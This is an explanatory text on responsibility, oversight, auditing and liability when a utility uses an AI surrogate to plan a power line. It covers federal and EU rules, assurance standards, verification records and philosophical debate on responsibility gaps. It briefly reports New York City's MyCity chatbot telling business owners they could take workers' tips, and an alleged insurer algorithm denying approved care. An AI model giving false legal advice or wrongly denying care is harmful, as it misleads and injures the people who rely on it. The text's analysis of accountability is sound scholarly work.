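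M-25-21 adds minimum practices that federal agencies must follow for "high-impact" uses of AI, unless they obtain a waiver. These include testing the system before use, assessing its impact and monitoring it for harm. A use is high-impact if the system's output is a principal basis for a decision that significantly affects matters such as people's rights, their access to services, public safety or critical infrastructure. The rules could apply to a federal agency that had to approve a power line, but they would not bind the utility or a state commission.

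Much depends on the meaning of "principal basis". In *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process*, Kupor (2026), the director of the Office of Personnel Management, interprets the term for decisions about job applicants. He calls the test "functional, not formal". An AI output can be the principal basis even if a person approves it, because the test depends on where the justification comes from. It comes from the model if the official merely restates the model's reasons, and from the official if she examines the underlying documents, reaches her own conclusion and records it.

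This is a better test than asking whether a human was present. For Plan B, it would distinguish an official who repeated the AI-drafted comparison from one who opened the simulation results and questioned the value of a lost MWh. But Kupor also wants to be sure that the official would have reached the same result from the source documents, and nobody can establish that once the official has seen the model's answer. An agency could get some evidence by having other officials decide a sample of cases without AI and comparing the results.

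Kupor wrote the memo to encourage agencies to use AI, and he concludes that several common uses in hiring are generally not high-impact. In FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology welcomed the memo's clear instructions but worried that a tool could strongly influence an outcome without being labeled high-impact. That concern is justified because, under these rules, an agency that relies on an official's independent review may not have to test the tool, even though experiments on human oversight give good reason to test both the tool and the official.

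Readers looking for the current federal rules may also find "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in place of "artificial intelligence", because an executive order of 29 September 2026 directs agencies to use the new terms in most official communications. NRC's *Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the agency's website has already begun using the new term. According to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*, the term covers the same technologies for now, and agencies do not have to reissue older documents. Even a simple surrogate used by a utility therefore counts as "super intelligence" if it met the old definition of AI.

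### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility for human oversight between the company that supplies a high-risk system and the organisation that uses it. Under Article 14, the supplier must design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months.

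Article 26's reference to authority matters because a reviewer who cannot stop a project offers little protection, as bank regulators recognised in their principle of effective challenge. But the Act does not specify what share of errors the overseer must catch, so a company could train her, give her the power to override the system and still not know whether she notices its mistakes.

For infrastructure, the Act's high-risk list covers AI systems used as safety components in managing and operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. One example in the Act's introductory text is a system that monitors water pressure. An AI system that warned grid operators of dangerous overloads would probably qualify. The utility's surrogate probably would not qualify as long as engineers used it only to compare future plans, because it would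 play no part in running the grid. The optimiser and the language model that drafts the report would be even less likely to qualify.

These duties were due to take effect in August 2026, but an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses on the high-risk list, including infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety legislation, such as lifts.

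Even then, the Act will do little for someone who objects to Plan B. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on high-risk AI, but it excludes the infrastructure category. This makes some sense, because a grid operator's overload warning is not a decision about a particular person. But the exclusion means that a village opposed to a new power line would have to rely on planning law and the general duty to give reasons.

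### Why approval does not relieve the engineer

If the commission approves Plan B, it accepts that the plan is in the public interest but does not certify the line loadings. The engineer remains responsible for those. If approval relieved her of that responsibility, she could leave her errors for the commission to catch, even though it was relying on her work to be correct.

The CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC paper explains that in nuclear licensing, the operator has to demonstrate that it controls the risks, and the regulator judges that demonstration. A utility engineer is in a similar position, because a licensing board can still question her about a calculation after the commission has accepted it.

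Suppose she discovers a month after the approval that the equipment register gave the wrong rating for a major line. The commission's order doesn't correct the error, so she still has to tell the utility and rerun the affected cases. The utility has to tell the commission if the error could change the choice of plan. The commission can then decide whether its reasons for the approval still hold.

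She has to defend the judgment that a lost MWh is worth more than 3,333 dollars only if she made it. If she chose the value in the optimiser's settings and presented the resulting ranking as a purely technical finding, she has to answer for that too.

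## What auditors can confirm, and the records they need

In the last example, the engineer found the wrong line rating by chance, whereas an auditor looks for such errors deliberately. Suppose that two years after the commission approves Plan B, a state audit office asks whether the utility screened the plan as it said in its report. The auditor did none of the engineering and has no vote on the plan. He compares what people said they did with the evidence they kept, using stated criteria such as a planning standard or the utility's own procedures.

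The auditor's conclusion is narrower than the engineer's or the commission's. The engineer vouches that the screening is fit for this decision, and the commission vouches that the plan is worth its price. The auditor can confirm that the engineer reran 900 doubtful cases on the dates she gave and got the results she reported. If he finds that she didn't, he knows that the commission relied on evidence that doesn't exist, but he still doesn't know whether the grid is unsafe.

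### Auditing a process, a system or a result

An audit of the utility's AI could mean several things. A process audit examines how the utility manages its models, including who may approve one and what staff must do after an update. A system audit tests the surrogate, for example by measuring its catch rate on overloads that its developers have never seen. A result audit traces one figure, such as Plan B's 300 MWh of unserved energy, back through the simulations to the inputs.

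A good finding in one of these audits is weak evidence about the others. The utility could have sound procedures and a surrogate that catches 97% of overloads, and still have entered the wrong rating for a major line. It could also have no procedures and get the 300 MWh right by luck, in which case its next study may be wrong.

The names of these services don't reliably indicate what the auditor will examine. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" for a check of an AI system's outcomes and "assurance" for one that also covers the process behind them. In financial auditing, however, an audit is a kind of assurance. A commission that wants someone to trace the 300 MWh should therefore request that specifically, rather than just an "audit" or "assurance".

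### Reasonable and limited assurance

International assurance standards recognise two levels of confidence. For limited assurance, the auditor might interview the engineer, read her record and check that its totals add up. He would then report that nothing had come to his attention to suggest that the screening differed from the report's description. For reasonable assurance, which is a high level of confidence but not a guarantee, he needs enough evidence to state that, in his opinion, the screening took place as described.

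Readers can easily mistake limited assurance for reasonable assurance, which is stronger, because an auditor who checked very little can still truthfully report that nothing suggesting a problem came to their attention.

Stronger evidence often comes from reperformance, in which the auditor repeats a procedure himself instead of taking someone's word for it. He could choose 30 of the engineer's full simulations at random and run them again. If 10% of her recorded results were invented, the chance that at least one of the 30 would expose this is

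1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%.

If only 1% of the results were invented, the chance that thirty reruns would include one falls to about 26%. Thirty reruns are therefore likely to catch widespread fabrication but miss an isolated error. They also can't reveal an overload that the engineer missed, because the auditor picks them from cases she has already simulated.

### Independence and outside experts

An auditor is independent if he has no stake in the result and did not take part in the work being audited. A California law, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), now sets detailed rules on independence for some AI audits. An auditor may not evaluate a system that he materially designed or operated for the client, or seek a job with the client during the audit. An audit firm may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the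 audit. The law does not treat reasonable payment from the client as a conflict by itself, although a firm that wants to be hired again has some reason to be lenient.

The act also creates a public registry, and from 1 January 2029 nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in the state without registering. The term covers only audits of the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system needs to comply with state law. Tracing Plan B's unserved energy back to the simulations would probably not count, unless a state law required the utility to have particular controls on its models. Registration is not an endorsement by the state. According to CIO Dive, the governor signed the act together with SB 813, which establishes how independent organisations can assess AI systems for compliance with state law.

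An independent auditor may know too little about the utility's grid, since the people who understand it best tend to work for the utility. Financial auditors have long faced the same problem with oil reserves and pension liabilities, which they cannot estimate themselves. International Standard on Auditing 620 lets them use an outside expert, but they remain solely responsible for the audit opinion. They must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, and whether the expert's assumptions, methods and source data are good enough for the purpose. A related standard requires similar checks on an expert employed by the client.

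These rules were written for financial statements, but they apply well here. The auditor of the screening can hire a grid engineer to help him. He can't treat the seal on the report as conclusive, because the engineer who applied it works for the utility and he is auditing her work. He also couldn't ask a language model to review the simulations and cite it as his expert, because the standard defines an expert as an individual or organisation.

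### What a management-system certificate leaves out

ISO/IEC 42001 is the best-known AI standard that an organisation can be certified against. SIST (2026), Slovenia's standards institute, summarises it as requirements and guidance for establishing, implementing, maintaining and continually improving an AI management system. Here "system" means the organisation's policies and procedures, not its software. A certificate of conformity records an outside body's finding that these policies and procedures meet the standard, so it is a different kind of certificate from the mathematical one for Plan B's cost.

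A second standard, ISO/IEC 42006, applies to the bodies that issue those certificates. ISO (2025) describes it as adding to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems, and IEC (2025) says its requirements support a certifier's claim to be competent, consistent and reliable. BSI's *BS ISO/IEC 42006:2025* (2025) says the extra rules exist because this is a new certification market whose staff need specific competence criteria. A buyer can reasonably ask whether a certifier meets these requirements.

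A certificate is evidence about the process, however good the certifier. SAI Assurance's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Information Technology Artificial Intelligence Management Systems* acknowledges that the standard manages risk across an organisation "rather than looking at the details of specific AI applications". The company sells assurance services, so it has no obvious reason to understate what the standard covers. A certified utility should have a rule for testing new models, but the certificate doesn't show that anyone followed it for this surrogate, that the surrogate passed, or that Plan B's 300 MWh is correct.

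### An early test of third-party assurance

Kim and colleagues tried to build a method that covers both process and outcomes. It includes a chart of who is responsible at each stage of an AI project, interview questions for each role, a grading table with levels from "lagging" to "industry-leading", and a report template. The lowest overall grade is for inadequate access to perform the evaluation, which is sensible because an auditor who could not see the evidence should say so rather than guess.

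Two of the researchers applied the method to two real systems. One was a tool that had tagged business documents at a large private firm until the firm retired it. They interviewed four employees there. The other system, still in testing, helped a public agency allocate housing assistance, and they interviewed seven people there. They also gave six specialists in AI auditing and governance a ten-minute presentation of the method and asked for their opinions.

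The interviews exposed serious problems. Managers had pushed for the document tool largely to show that the firm was doing something with AI, despite little evidence that the tool was feasible. Staff had not properly consulted its intended users. A user of the housing tool wanted to know how the model affected people downstream but had no way to find out.

Interviewees' memories were a weak source, however. Staff had left both projects, three successive teams had worked on the housing tool, and one interviewee struggled to recall work done long before. The researchers also did not collect the systems' data, performance results or documentation, so they barely tested the half of the method that deals with outcomes. Their centre receives funding from the accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance. The study is decent evidence that an outsider with good questions can find faults in how an organisation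 runs an AI project, but it does not yet show that an auditor using the method would catch a wrong number.

One of the specialists could not imagine any organisation they had worked with voluntarily submitting to third-party assurance. A commission could solve that problem for a utility by making an audit a condition of approval.

### Recovering the basis of an old output

An audit has to rest on a record made at the time, because running the AI again often fails to reproduce the original result. *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)* (Ozturk and Aydiner, 2026) cites a study in which accuracy varied by up to 15% across repeated runs of five language models, even with settings intended to produce the same answer each time. In another test, 1,000 runs of one prompt produced 80 different outputs. Special software made all 1,000 identical, but only in the configuration that its developers tested.

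KLM is a proposed open format for such a record. It links each claim in an AI output to the evidence for it, with version numbers, and requires unknowns to be marked as such, with a reason. Ozturk and Aydiner both belong to the organisation that develops the software they tested, and nobody has independently replicated their results. The failures they report are therefore more believable than the successes, and they are also more useful to an auditor.

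In one experiment, the software found text containing the answer for each of 221 questions, but in 118 of these cases it cut that text before passing the material to the language model. A log would have shown that the software found the right document, even though the model never received the relevant part. After a repair, the model received the text in all 221 cases. For the utility, a list of the files an AI retrieved is therefore weak evidence of what its report is based on.

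Another experiment used the number of words a claim shared with its evidence to score how well the evidence supported it. Claims that the evidence contradicted scored higher on average (0.89) than claims it supported (0.78). Changing one number or date can make a sentence false but leave nearly all its words the same. A separate tool for detecting contradictions caught 52 of 59 in a constructed test. On real answers, its main version caught 33 of 59 invented ones and wrongly flagged 46 of 137 sound ones. An auditor should open the source before accepting an automatic "supported by source" mark.

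The researchers also put one of the software's own records from live use through six checks. Its digital signature was authentic, which can show who signed the record but not that the record is complete. The record failed three checks, and two could not be measured.

The paper also distinguishes two things an auditor might want: restoration, which is retrieving the exact evidence behind an old output, and re-derivation, which is repeating the original selection with the original settings and getting the same evidence. The researchers propose testing both after a software update but have not yet done so. It is therefore not known whether either still works after an update, which is what matters most to an auditor who arrives two years later. The utility can run a simple version of this test itself by picking a study from before the last update and asking staff to produce everything behind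 one figure.

### A verification record for the overload screening

A verification record shows what AI contributed, what people checked, what they checked it against, and what they found. The engineer needs one anyway, in case a licensing board asks her to prove that she was in responsible charge. The record for the overload screening might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Context of use | Which of 20,000 operating cases would overload a line or transformer? For comparing Plans A and B, with peak demand up to 1,250 MW and at most two pieces of equipment out of service. Not for voltages or live operation. |
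| Model version | Surrogate 4.2, copy kept by the utility. Caught 97 of 100 known overloads in testing. |
| Inputs | March demand forecast, equipment register of 2 April, case list 7. Two missing transformer ratings replaced with typical values. |
| AI contribution | The surrogate flagged 1,368 cases and cleared 18,632. A language model drafted the text. The engineer chose the cases and limits. |
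| Checks | Full simulation of all 1,368 flagged cases, 900 cleared cases with predicted loads of 95–100%, 250 cleared cases with unfamiliar outages, and 300 other cleared cases chosen at random. Line ratings not checked on site: no time before filing. |
| Outcome | 388 overloads among the flagged cases, 11 among those near the limit, none in the other 550. Total 399. |
| Reviewer | A grid engineer from another department, with authority to stop the report. Spent 22 hours and asked for the 250 unfamiliar cases. |
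| Unresolved doubts | Rare outage combinations may hide further overloads. The simulation shares the surrogate's forecast and ratings. |
| Reason for acceptance | Remaining misses are unlikely to change the choice of plan. The final design will go through full simulation before construction. |

The table is only a summary, so the utility also has to keep the input files, the surrogate's prediction for every case, and the simulation logs. It should store a digital fingerprint of each file, a short code computed from the contents that changes if anyone alters them. The forecast, the optimiser and the drafted report need separate records. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends linking such records into a chain from source data to final action, with an entry for every handoff between AI agents.

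The note about line ratings matters as much as the completed checks. Without it, a reader could not tell whether the engineer had checked the ratings, forgotten them or thought them unimportant.

The total is one short of the 400 true overloads because none of the engineer's checks happened to include the case that the surrogate got badly wrong. Every entry in the record is true, so an auditor could correctly confirm them all without finding the missed overload.

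### When the model no longer exists

The utility can rerun its surrogate because it kept a copy. If the surrogate had run on the supplier's computers instead, and the supplier had shut it down a year after the approval, nobody could now reproduce the 18,632 clearances.

If the utility saved each prediction, the auditor can still check a good deal. He can run any cleared case through the full simulation and compare the result with the prediction. He can also check that the totals in the report match the saved predictions, and that the test results are for the version used in the study. In KLM's terms, restoration is still possible but re-derivation is not. If the utility saved only the totals, he can check very little, because he doesn't know which cases the surrogate cleared.

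Either way, he can't find out what the surrogate would have predicted for a new case, or test it for a weakness that engineers discovered later. Running the same inputs through the supplier's newer model would only show how the newer model behaves. For work that an engineer has to seal, the utility should therefore ask in its contract for a copy of the model, or at least for enough notice before a shutdown to run further tests.

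It also has to decide how long to keep the files. California's act requires registered auditors to keep their evidence for ten years, but a power line may last fifty years, and a design error could surface at any time.

### When each run gives a different answer

An AI agent that chooses its own simulations may produce a different study each time. Suppose the engineer has an agent estimate Plan B's unserved energy five times and gets 280, 290, 300, 310 and 520 MWh a year. She reports only the middle value, 300, even though Plan B exceeded the reliability limit of 500 MWh in one of the runs.

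An auditor who reran the agent once would probably get a figure near 300 and conclude that the report was sound. Rerunning it is a poor test here because the fault lies in what the engineer left out. The record has to list every run, including those she stopped or discarded, and give her reason for choosing the one she used. The auditor can then check what the agent did differently in the run that produced 520. It may have made a mistake, or it may have tried a pair of outages that it did not try in the other four runs.

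Differences in wording between runs don't matter much for a drafted report, because the auditor can check whether each number and claim in the version sent to the commission matches the simulation files.

### Whether the record is only paperwork

Engineers have good reason to suspect that such records will exist mainly to protect the firm. Kim and colleagues worry about "performative compliance", in which organisations go through an evaluation for appearances. A language model can fill in all nine fields in seconds, including plausible doubts. Honest entries also create legal risk. If Plan B fails, opposing lawyers will cite the entry admitting that nobody checked the ratings on site, so the firm's own lawyers may prefer to leave it blank. Insurers that ask for records may see only versions without such admissions.

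The objection is right about records that nobody tests, but it is weaker where an auditor can compare the entries with evidence their author does not control. The auditor can recompute the fingerprints of the model and input files, rerun a sample of the simulations, recount the overloads, and search the computer logs for runs that the record omits. The logs will also show whether the reviewer opened the files, and whether the engineer wrote down the context of use before or after seeing the results.

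The last two fields are harder to test. An auditor can't prove that the engineer had no further doubts, though he can look for signs of them in her emails and the reviewer's comments. He should look harder if the field is empty after a study of 20,000 cases. He also can't certify that her reason for accepting the result was good, since that is an engineering judgment. He can check that the evidence she cites exists and that the utility kept the promise her acceptance depended on. If the utility began construction without running the full simulation of the final design, her reason no longer holds, and the simulation logs will show that the run is missing.

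The utility needs a nine-field record where a wrong result could change which plan the commission approves or leave an overload in the grid. Keeping that much evidence for every use of AI, including writing meeting minutes, would waste time and probably produce the empty paperwork that engineers fear.

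## Dividing responsibility when no one person controls the whole result

Even when everyone involved keeps honest records, a mistake can be nobody's fault, and somebody still has to explain it and pay to fix it. Suppose the commission approves Plan B, and the full simulation of the final design reveals the one overload that the surrogate and the engineer's checks both missed. By then the utility has ordered a transformer that is too small, and replacing it will cost 10 million dollars. Yet the supplier tested the surrogate properly, the engineer chose sensible checks and reported them truthfully, and the utility gave her enough time.

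### Matthias's responsibility gap

Andreas Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), argued that learning machines would increasingly cause harm for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. His argument has four steps:

1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it. She must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose among suitable alternatives.
2. The specification of an ordinary machine gives its operator control, because she can use it to predict what the machine will do. She accepts responsibility by running the machine as specified. If the machine departs from the specification, the manufacturer is responsible.
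3. A learning machine acquires its behaviour from data or from experience in use, so neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. For some of its actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

One of his examples is a group of lifts in an office tower that learn from passengers' movements. An executive waits half an hour on the 34th floor and misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will eventually become as short as possible. But the lifts learn by trial and error, so they have to make some mistakes first.

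Matthias accepts that ordinary accidents sometimes have no culprit either. If a technician on Earth loses a Mars vehicle in a sandstorm because radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the cost. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common. He also thinks people can't realistically give up the machines, because simpler programs can't do the same work.

### Testing the argument against a person who signed

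The engineer controlled whether her report relied on the cases the surrogate cleared, even though she did not control which cases it cleared. She could have rerun more cases, stated a narrower use or refused to sign. Signing therefore meets Matthias's own condition for responsibility. His idea that an operator accepts responsibility by switching on a machine fits a signatory even better, because she accepts it explicitly when she applies her seal.

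Not knowing how the surrogate works might not excuse her. Zeiser (2024) points out in *Owning Decisions* that someone who relied on an opaque system may deserve blame for negligence even if they cannot explain the decision.

Foresight is harder, because nobody could have predicted that the surrogate would miss this particular case. But the engineer knew from testing that it missed about 3% of overloads, and she had reason to expect some of the worst misses among unfamiliar outages. Matthias considers this kind of reply in a footnote and says that a statistic, such as 97% of lifts performing well, doesn't guarantee against errors and so doesn't settle who is responsible. He would be right if taking responsibility meant promising that no error would occur, but engineers don't promise that. An engineer who sizes a drain for a storm with a 1% chance of occurring each year can't say when the storm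 will come, but must still answer for the size of the pipe.

Training starts a neural network from random settings and adjusts it on random batches of data, so the result is one of a vast number of possible networks. In *Mele's Digital Zygote*, Søgaard and Stamatiou (2025) conclude that developers cannot separate a network's foreseeable predictions from its unforeseeable ones, and so must be responsible for all of them or none. They don't think this creates a new responsibility gap, because they believe the same is true of human actions.

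Their dilemma depends on counting an event as foreseeable only if most people would give it a high probability. By that definition, nobody can foresee the 1% storm, and the engineer would have nothing to answer for if the drain flooded. It is more useful to ask which kinds of error she could foresee and which precautions were worth taking.

Matthias's point about specifications applies only partly to the surrogate, which does not keep learning while engineers use it. The written context of use and the test results serve much of the purpose of a specification. His point is stronger for lifts that keep adapting, or for a language model that its supplier can replace overnight.

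In another footnote, he considers having a human expert verify every output and take responsibility for it, but rejects this because his example, a lung cancer diagnosis system, is meant for places without an expert. If every machine had an expert beside it, he argues, nobody would need the machine. In the engineering case, the utility does have an expert, and it uses the surrogate because she can check a few thousand cases much faster than she could simulate 20,000. Matthias is right, though, that supervision fails when a machine has information the supervisor lacks or works too fast for her to follow.

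Matthias's argument therefore fails for most signed results, but it does apply to the transformer, where nobody deserves blame if everyone took reasonable care. The lack of blame looks worse than it is because Matthias largely treats moral and legal responsibility as the same thing. According to *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate a gap in culpability from gaps in accountability, which arise when people struggle to trace or explain what a complex system did. The engineer can explain her checks to a licensing board, and the utility can pay for the transformer, even though neither did anything wrong.

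### Whether there is a gap at all

*The Accountability Horizon* (2026) uses "fatalists" for people who think nobody can close the responsibility gap and "deflationists" for those who think existing institutions can cope with it. Tigard (2020), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, goes further and denies that the technology creates a gap. He sees moral responsibility as a flexible process that can accommodate new technology.

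The philosopher John Danaher sets out Tigard's reasoning in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. If people can trace the harm to someone responsible, there is no gap. If they can't, and a machine is not a fitting target for blame, then nobody is, and demanding a culprit is a mistake.

This is usually a good answer for a signed result, because people can trace the reliance on the AI to whoever signed. It is less satisfying in the case of the transformer. Telling the utility not to look for a culprit may be correct, but it describes the same situation Matthias did and doesn't settle who pays.

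Tigard also observes that people often can't give adequate reasons for their own decisions, and that others still demand answers from them. Søgaard and Stamatiou ask in reply how penalties for designers could correspond to the harm attributable to a neural network when its training is so unpredictable. A licensing board that judges an engineer only by the outcome has a similar problem, because it may punish her for bad luck. It can reduce that risk by asking what she knew when she signed.

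Danaher thinks some responsibility gaps are welcome, because leaving a tragic choice to a machine can spare people a heavy burden. A grid operator who has to cut power to one of two districts in an emergency might be glad to let a program choose. But somebody has to set the program's priorities beforehand, and that person has time to consider them and can be asked about them later.

### Meaningful human control

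Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven offer a way to prevent responsibility gaps when designing a system. Zeiser summarises their account of "meaningful human control" as two conditions. The system must track the relevant moral reasons, and its performance must be traceable to at least one human who understands it well enough and is willing to take responsibility for it.

The utility screens operating cases to keep equipment safe and customers supplied, so a missed overload is worse than a false alarm. If the supplier trained the surrogate to treat the two errors as equally bad, it poorly tracks the utility's reason for screening. The utility could ask for a version that flags more doubtful cases. The utility meets the tracing condition only if the engineer who signs understands what the surrogate can and cannot do.

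These conditions are easier to meet in a planning study than in automated driving, the subject of *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems*, because the engineer has weeks to decide and a person in the vehicle may have only seconds. They are still incomplete because, as Zeiser notes, the framework does not clearly specify whose reasons a system should track. An optimiser could closely track the utility's wish to save money while neglecting the public's interest in reliable power.

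### Many hands

In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson described "the problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision that it is hard to say who is morally responsible for the result. He preferred to judge each official by their own contribution rather than blame only the person at the top or the group as a whole.

That can be difficult even when everyone's contribution is known. Suppose the surrogate predicts that a line will carry 93% of its rating. Demand turns out 3% higher than forecast, the surrogate's prediction is too low by a similar margin, and an error in the equipment register adds another 3%. The true load is then

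93% × 1.03³ ≈ 101.6%.

The line is overloaded, but any two of these errors would have left it loaded to about 98.7%. The forecaster, the supplier and the keeper of the register can each truthfully say that their error was small and would have been harmless without the others. Judging the errors separately therefore doesn't establish who is responsible for the overload. Someone had to be responsible for adding the errors together and leaving enough margin, and in this study that was the engineer.

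Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, argue that the many people who contribute to a result increasingly work for different organisations, linked by the data that flows between them. This makes the engineer's task harder, because she can question the forecaster in her own organisation but may have no right to question a company that supplied training data to her supplier.

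In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze also traces the responsibility gap partly to large design teams, which dilute each member's agency. He proposes that designers take vicarious responsibility for what their systems do, somewhat as a parent might apologise for damage a child caused. That would give the people harmed somebody to talk to, but a supplier's apology would not help the engineer decide how much margin to leave.

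### The moral crumple zone

When many people contribute to a failure, the person closest to it often takes the blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls this person a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, a person who had little control absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

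One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the control system had sent a signal to close it. Much of the blame fell on the operators who misread the situation.

An organisation can also point to its human reviewers when someone criticises its software. *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm* (Killoran and Park, 2026) describes a lawsuit against the insurer UnitedHealth, in which the families of deceased patients allege that an algorithm called nH Predict systematically denied care that physicians had approved. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says that the tool was only a guide and that human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was ongoing when the paper was written. If UnitedHealth's account is correct, it matters a great deal how much time the reviewers had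 and how freely they could disagree with the tool.

Unlike a plant operator in an emergency, the utility's engineer can refuse before anything goes wrong. She loses that advantage if she would be fired for refusing, or if she has only a day to check a report that needs a week. The manager who set the deadline is then responsible for it. The engineer is still responsible for sealing work she knew she had not checked, and neither can use the other's fault as an excuse.

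### Four ways to divide responsibility

Suppose that simulating another 500 unfamiliar cases would have cost the utility 20,000 dollars and reduced the chance of a 10-million-dollar error by half a percentage point. The expected saving is

0.005 × 10,000,000 = 50,000 dollars,

so the simulations would have been worth running. Whether anyone runs them depends partly on who would bear the loss.

If the engineer alone answers for the whole result, she has good reason to understand how its parts fit together, and the public has one person to question. But if she could lose at most 1 million dollars in savings and insurance, her expected saving from the extra simulations is only 5,000 dollars, and she could not pay for the transformer anyway. The risk to her licence may instead make her overcautious, so that she demands thousands of checks of little value or refuses to use AI that would have improved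 the study. She also becomes a moral crumple zone whenever she lacks the time, knowledge or power to check everything.

**Layered signatures.** A demand specialist could sign the forecast, a grid engineer the screening and a third engineer the costs. NSPE's code of ethics allows one engineer to coordinate and seal a whole project, provided that qualified engineers seal the technical segments they prepared. The advantage is that each person signs only what he or she knows. The scheme fails when the problem lies in how the parts combine, as in the line with three small errors. If the three signatories shared the loss equally, the extra simulations would save each of them about 16,700 dollars, so none would pay 20,000 dollars to run them alone.

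One option is to hold the utility liable, since it can pay for the transformer and controls the deadlines, staffing and choice of software. If it is liable for the whole 50,000 dollars, it has a reason to order the simulations. HPAC Engineering's *ACEC Research* (2026) reports the ACEC Research Institute's conclusion that the most significant AI risks to engineering firms are organisational rather than technological, which is another reason to hold the firm liable.

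Holding the organisation behind an AI system responsible spares injured people from having to investigate a supply chain. New York City's MyCity chatbot told business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal, modelled on medieval rules about dogs, that would require the organisation behind such a system to correct the mistakes and compensate anyone harmed.

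The weakness of this scheme is that a firm may treat damages as a cost of doing business. A regulated utility may be able to pass the cost on to customers through higher rates, unless the commission refuses. If only the firm answers for the result, no individual has to be able to explain it.

One option is to make the supplier liable, because only the supplier can correct a weakness in the surrogate for every customer at once. If a weakness costs each of 50 utilities 50,000 dollars in expected losses, a supplier liable for those losses would have a reason to spend up to 2.5 million dollars fixing it. But the supplier doesn't know how each customer will use the surrogate, so it might protect itself by forbidding any use in sealed work. A utility that expected the supplier to pay might also check less carefully.

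None of these is enough alone. The best arrangement for the utility is probably to have specialists sign their parts and one engineer sign for how the parts fit together, with the utility paying for any loss first and then recovering from the supplier the share the supplier caused. English law firms divide responsibility in a roughly similar way. Solicitors Journal's *Generative AI and the Irreducible Duty* explains that lawyers answer personally for what they put before a court, while the firm's compliance officer is responsible for regulatory compliance when the firm introduces new technology.

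### Hilbert's five layers

The communication scholar Martin Hilbert proposed a more detailed way to divide responsibility in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who's to blame for a rogue AI* describes how he follows human choices through five layers of an AI system's life. For the missed overload, they might look like this:

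| Layer | Choice to examine |
|---|---|
| Objective | The supplier trained the surrogate to keep its average error low, which gave rare cases little weight. |
| Training and alignment | The supplier included few cases with two simultaneous outages. |
| Deployment | The utility decided to use the surrogate for all 20,000 cases. |
| User's instructions | The engineer chose the cases and the loading limits. |
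| Ongoing care | The supplier did or did not pass on warnings from other customers. |

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how to divide responsibility under the applicable law. Liability requires more than having made the decision, such as proof that a reasonable alternative would have reduced the danger. He argues that developers can still be responsible for known kinds of failure even if they couldn't predict every output.

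The layers help identify whom to question, but, as Hilbert acknowledges, they do not assign percentages of responsibility. They also suit signed work less well than a chatbot. The user's layer covers the instructions given to the system, but most of the engineer's responsibility arises later, when she decides how to check the output and whether to rely on it. The commission's approval has no obvious layer either. An investigator should add both the engineer's decisions about the output and the commission's approval.

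Hilbert identifies four obstacles: harm may come from several companies' decisions together, the evidence may be inside an opaque system, later changes may alter how the system behaves, and lawsuits are slow. To address the hidden evidence, he suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care. That would help a utility whose supplier refuses to disclose its tests, and would give the supplier a reason to keep records of them.

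### What the law requires of suppliers and users

Courts can hold someone liable for what an AI system does without finding that the system itself had a guilty mind. Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own* discusses a proposal by Daniel Gervais and John Nay to attribute an AI system's conduct to the people or organisations that developed, deployed or used it. They note that the law already attributes intent to corporations and makes employers answer for their employees.

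California no longer allows part of Matthias's argument as a legal defence. Since January 2026, a defendant there who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Mondaq's *California Eliminates The "Autonomous AI" Defense* explains that the law, AB 316, still lets defendants dispute whether they caused the harm, whether it was foreseeable and how much of it was someone else's fault. A California utility therefore couldn't blame the surrogate for acting on its own, but it could argue that nobody could have foreseen the error. Records of testing and review would support that argument.

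Under negligence law, an injured person usually has to show that the company knew or should have known of the danger. Strict liability removes that requirement. DT Next's *Product liability*, an editorial in favour of suing AI companies, compares strict liability to the liability of a tiger's owner. If the tiger bites a neighbour, the owner is liable no matter how well they trained or guarded it.

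The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies a form of strict liability to software, including AI, that suppliers place on the market after 9 December 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively hard to prove. The supplier remains liable for defects that its own updates introduce, and it can't exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

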